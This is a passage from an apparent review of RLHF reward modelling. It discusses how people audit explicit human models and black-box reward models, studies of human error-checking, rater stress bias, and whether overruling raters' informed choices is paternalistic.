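The form of the explanation mattered. One type showed how strongly a feature affected the reward but not whether the effect was good or bad. In the dog example, feedback on these explanations made the car perform much worse than it did with no explanations. Mahmud and colleagues also assumed that testers always rank explanations correctly, and they report no trial with human testers.

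In the coding example, a tester who saw a one-point credit for confident tone might reject it at once. That would take much less work than collecting 400 comparisons, and it would also work on a black-box reward model if the explanation of what the model rewards was accurate. But some people don't realise that tone influences them, and others may be embarrassed to admit that they like a confident tone, so the experiment with test results is a useful check on what they say.

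Accurate explanations of neural networks are also hard to produce. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) found that existing techniques often highlighted irrelevant changes in the reward. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains a reward by showing how it would change if the system had behaved differently. These explanations were informative but didn't give a perfect understanding of the reward, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

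### Would anyone notice the mistake?

A readable model can contain errors in parts that nobody checks. Experiments on other kinds of readable models suggest that people are worse at finding mistakes than we might hope.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check formal rules for a robot playing capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They tended to approve the rules, and when the rules allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Translating the rules into English didn't significantly help. People who knew formal methods did better but were often overconfident.

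Readability can make errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what it would predict. But people who saw the formula were less likely to correct its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

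The same experiments suggest remedies. When the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, the disadvantage almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected its mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate first. Before looking at the model, an auditor could similarly write down how they expect raters to choose, and then examine unusual pairs more closely.

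People judge a readable reward function better when they can also check it against examples. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) had 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning choose between pairs of reward functions for a small game. When they could only read the functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 93% when they also saw how closely each function agreed with an expert's ranking of 12 examples of play.

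The expert's ranking in that study was correct because the researchers generated it from the game's true score. If it had come from raters who mistook confidence for correctness, a high agreement score would have made their mistake look correct. A safer general check is to pick some comparisons at random, give raters more time and information, and see where their choices change. The auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular bias to do this.

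None of these studies compared explicit human models with black-box reward models, and no other published user study appears to have done so. A fair comparison would give some auditors an explicit human model and others a black-box reward model, both trained on feedback from raters with a known false belief, and measure how many auditors in each group found and fixed the error. For now, the claim that explicit models are easier to audit rests mostly on what an auditor could do in principle.

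### Language models inside the human model

The newest explicit models, such as CLIPS and AutoToM, get some of their probabilities from language models. This brings back part of the opacity that explicit models were supposed to avoid. Suppose a developer asks a language model how often a rater who cares only about working code would choose the confident answer, and gets 73%. That number depends on an assumption about δ, but δ doesn't appear in the program.

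An auditor can still test the language model from outside. The model's answer should fall to 50% when the question mentions that both programs passed their tests, and the auditor can compare its answers with and without that mention to the choices of real raters. This is easier than testing a reward score, because raters' choices can show that a prediction is false, but no single observation shows what an answer is worth. If the prediction is wrong, the auditor has no δ to change, so the developer has to add one or find a better language model.

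Tuning these systems may also require knowing the right answers. Horter and colleagues used examples of human choices that they already knew to be sound or biased. They set their method's threshold for discounting a choice according to how well it separated the two groups. For many questions about what people value, the right answers are not known.

### What the designer leaves out

Someone also has to choose which features and goals to include in the model. Merker and colleagues had GPT-5.2 remove features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to a fork. This spares people pointless questions, but the robot will never ask about the fork, even if the owner would hate to have coffee spilled on it.

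Publishing the list at least lets people object to what is missing. A developer could also add a small neural network to predict whatever the named features fail to explain, and report how much it improves the predictions. A large improvement would mean the list is missing something important. A small one would be less informative, because the model can attribute the effect of a missing belief to a named feature, as it does with δ and tone.

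Most human models leave out raters' working conditions. In their proposal *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and at length. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of all choices come from strained raters, whose preferences shift by 15 percentage points, so the overall share of choices favouring such answers shifts by three points. If that share moves from 50% to 53%, the reward model scores the favoured answer 0.12 higher. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this gap, because their choices would shift in the same direction.

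The idea is plausible but has not yet been tested. The evidence that this kind of work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the percentages are illustrative. The planned pilot would measure the emotional style of answers from three versions of an open model, Tulu 3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot can't show whether raters' stress caused any pattern in the results. Tulu 3 is also poorly suited to studying the effects of human stress, because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in its preference training.

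A developer with its own raters could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning the same pairs to the start or the end of the working day. An 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference would require about 4,400 comparisons in each group, which a large developer could afford. If the difference appeared, an explicit human model could include a term for it. The experiment would test for fatigue and the strain that builds up over a day, but not for the effects of months of distressing work.

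### Overruling what people choose

Setting δ to 0.5 overrules thousands of choices that raters made, which some people will find paternalistic. But following every choice isn't neutral either. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people sometimes choose things that harm them because they don't know the effects. A rater who picks a confident answer because they wrongly believe it works is a mild example.

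*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) counts interference as unjustified paternalism when the person is acting on well-informed and considered values rather than in ignorance. By this standard, an even split in the experiment would justify removing the credit for tone, because raters would have stopped favouring confident answers once they knew that both programs worked. If they still chose the confident answer 73% of the time, removing the credit would override an informed preference.

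Horter and colleagues don't apply this test. They assume that people have true preferences which biases can hide. This assumption is fairly harmless when logic determines the right answer, as in the Linda question, but much riskier for matters of taste, where the language model's judgments of the choices might just reflect different preferences. Asking raters to reconsider the discounted choices with more information would reduce the risk.

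Information can't settle every case. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* also discusses people who have adapted to unfair treatment and wrongly believe they deserve no better. They might confirm their choices even after seeing all the relevant facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that preferences shouldn't be the foundation of alignment. A developer who overrides an informed choice on such grounds is relying on a moral view about what is good for that person, and should say so.
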